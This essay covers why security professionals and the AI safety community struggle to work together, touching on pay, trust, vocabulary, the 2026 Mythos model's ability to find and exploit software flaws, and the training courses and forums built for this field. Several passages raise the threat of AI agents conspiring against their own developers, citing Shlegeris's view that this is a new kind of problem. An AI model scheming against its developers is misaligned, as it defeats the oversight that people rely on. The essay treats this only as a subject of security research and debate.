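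On LessWrong, both posts open with an automated rejection notice citing a rule against work that a language model has written or edited. The notice shows only that a filter flagged the posts, and has no bearing on what Farlow knows about her customers. Neither post has any replies, so the people in AI safety she most wanted to reach haven't tested her account in public. It is still one person's view, and although she is well placed to judge, she also has a course to sell.

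Others share her concern about the terminology. The National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) agenda devoted the second session of an April 2026 meeting to defining AI security, distinguishing it from cybersecurity and AI safety, and identifying a shared vocabulary. Lin and colleagues trace the confusion to two research communities that developed separately.

### After Mythos

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 tested Farlow's explanation about hype. The model could find flaws in important software and turn them into working attacks without expert help, and Anthropic gave it only to a limited number of companies. Schneier (2026) writes in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* that the news "rocked the internet security community" and that the lack of detail angered many observers.

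Early reactions were contradictory. Kudelski Security's *A Reasoned Take on Mythos for Security Leaders* dismissed much of the talk about a model too powerful to release as a publicity stunt, like the one that accompanied OpenAI's GPT-2 years before. It also described an astonishing number of security people as depressed by the announcement, though none of them had yet been able to try the model.

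Within weeks, the security company Palo Alto Networks had found 75 bugs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, it told Axios in *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The models were also getting better at combining several minor flaws into one serious attack. Security professionals ask for this kind of demonstration, and it seems to have persuaded them. In *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, Elze (2026) wrote that anyone who denied the model was impressive was "coping".

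Elze's main complaint was that his colleagues were again forgetting how intruders usually get in. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Joshua Saxe, who previously led AI security at Meta, considers it uncontroversial by now that language models are powerful tools for both attack and defence. He nevertheless opposes harsher rules on releasing them, a position many safety advocates would dislike. One of his reasons is that such rules would hamper start-ups and independent researchers who work on behalf of defenders.

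By August the mood at the summer's hacker conferences was fairly practical. In DomainTools' *Cybersecurity Reading List* (2026), the writer admitted to a "curmudgeonly" first instinct about AI but had enjoyed talking to people who were building things with it.

The models of 2026 seem to have changed security professionals' minds about what AI can do, at least among those who publish their opinions. There is no comparable evidence that the models changed their minds about whether an AI system might pursue aims of its own. A defender can accept that a model finds 75 bugs in a month and still see it as a tool in the hands of an attacker, which makes it a more urgent version of the iPhone problem. Recruiters no longer have to persuade these professionals that AI is powerful, but they still have to argue that it might have its own aims, and bug counts don't support that argument.

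### How much the mindset explains

The complaints fall into four groups. For each, one can ask whether it would exist if nobody in alignment had borrowed the phrase "security mindset".

| Cause | Example | Would it exist anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and career | Experts had better-paid jobs with more prestige | Yes |
| Trust | Applicants avoided Google; the employer worried about its secrets | Yes |
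| Beliefs about AI risk | Many professionals worried more about surveillance or present-day flaws | Yes, though it might surprise recruiters less |
| Vocabulary | "AI security" has at least three meanings | Mostly |

Pay is the clearest example of friction that isn't specific to AI alignment. The professional who laughed at Karnofsky said that everyone made the same request, and most of those employers had presumably never heard of Yudkowsky. The trouble with accountants and the suspicion among machine learning academics suggest that much of the distrust has general causes too. Farlow complains at length about words with double meanings, but neither of her posts uses the phrase "security mindset".

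The phrase "security mindset" could still have done harm in two places. One is Open Philanthropy's search for security experts, in which it had trouble finding people who adapted readily to unusual threat models. A recruiter who had learned from the alignment writers that security people can find the hidden assumption in any design might expect them to adapt easily and pass over a good candidate who began by asking about backups. However, Zabel and Muehlhauser don't describe turning anyone away for this reason, and an expert might adapt slowly just because the threats were new.

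The current recruiting pitch may be another source of friction. 80,000 Hours tells security professionals that in AI security "the methods and mindset are similar" to those of other cyber work. It adds that many AI security jobs are conventional cybersecurity with AI tools, which it considers useful but not its focus. The claim of similarity is accurate for someone who will protect a lab's model from thieves, but less accurate for someone who will guard against the model itself. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that AI agents conspiring against their developers would pose a problem with "fundamental structural differences" from today's most important security problems. A recruit who expected familiar work might be disappointed, but none of the first-hand accounts describes this.

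If the phrase "security mindset" had never existed, Open Philanthropy would probably still have struggled to fill its post in 2019, though it might have written a clearer job description.

### Forums and courses

People on the safety side have organised most of the attempts to bring the groups together. The AI Security Forum (2025) attracted about 200 people to a Las Vegas casino on 7 August 2025, alongside DEF CON. The location addressed one of Farlow's complaints, because security people did not have to travel to somebody else's conference. The speakers included Anthropic's security chief, a manager from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and researchers from RAND and the UK's AI Security Institute. *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025), a similar event earlier that year, brought together people from governments, AI labs, security teams and think tanks.

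Two of the talks in Las Vegas show how much the groups still had to argue about. Saxe planned to tell the audience that securing AI agents is not fundamentally different from earlier problems such as malware and ransomware. The industry had spent years looking for a universal solution to those, and succeeded only by combining many partial ones until the risk was acceptable. A few hours later, Shlegeris was due to explain why AI agents that plot against their developers are a new kind of problem that needs new solutions. Both could be right, because Saxe was describing agents that outsiders try to trick, while Shlegeris was describing agents that are themselves the adversary. But people who heard only Saxe would come away with a very different idea of what AI security requires than people who heard only Shlegeris.

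The first courses were for people interested in AI safety, but a later one was for security professionals. An early course, advertised by the AI Security Forum, was free, required no background in security, and was for people who wanted to learn the subject to advance AI safety. The first AI Security Bootcamp, announced in *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* (2025), taught safety researchers and engineers for four weeks in London in August 2025. For the second, *Applications Open*, from a team led by Pranav Gade, invited 10 to 12 security professionals with at least five years' experience to Singapore for a week in April 2026. They needed no knowledge of AI. The week overlapped with one large security conference and ended just before another, and the organisers paid for accommodation but generally not for travel.

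Coefficient Giving is willing to pay to train security engineers in AI risk, roughly the opposite of what its staff recommended in 2019, when it was still Open Philanthropy. The change makes sense if experienced people are the scarce resource. Chaver's *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* lists mid-career security engineers from AI labs, big cloud companies and national security among the greatest needs. Chaver directs them to Heron, which advises on security careers, and to Coefficient Giving's grants for people changing careers.

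The organisers' pages list the number of places, timetables and speakers, but not how many participants went on to work in AI security. Individual cases are also hard to follow. The clearest recorded success is a Google employee who applied for a rotation in security because of Zabel and Muehlhauser's post, but when someone later asked in the thread how the move had gone, nobody answered.

A course for a dozen people could make a difference to a field in which Chaver counts only about 120 contributors. But the week-long Singapore course gave priority to applicants already interested in the risks of advanced AI, so some participants might have changed jobs without it. To measure its effect, the organisers would need to compare where the participants were working a year later with where the applicants they had narrowly turned down were working.
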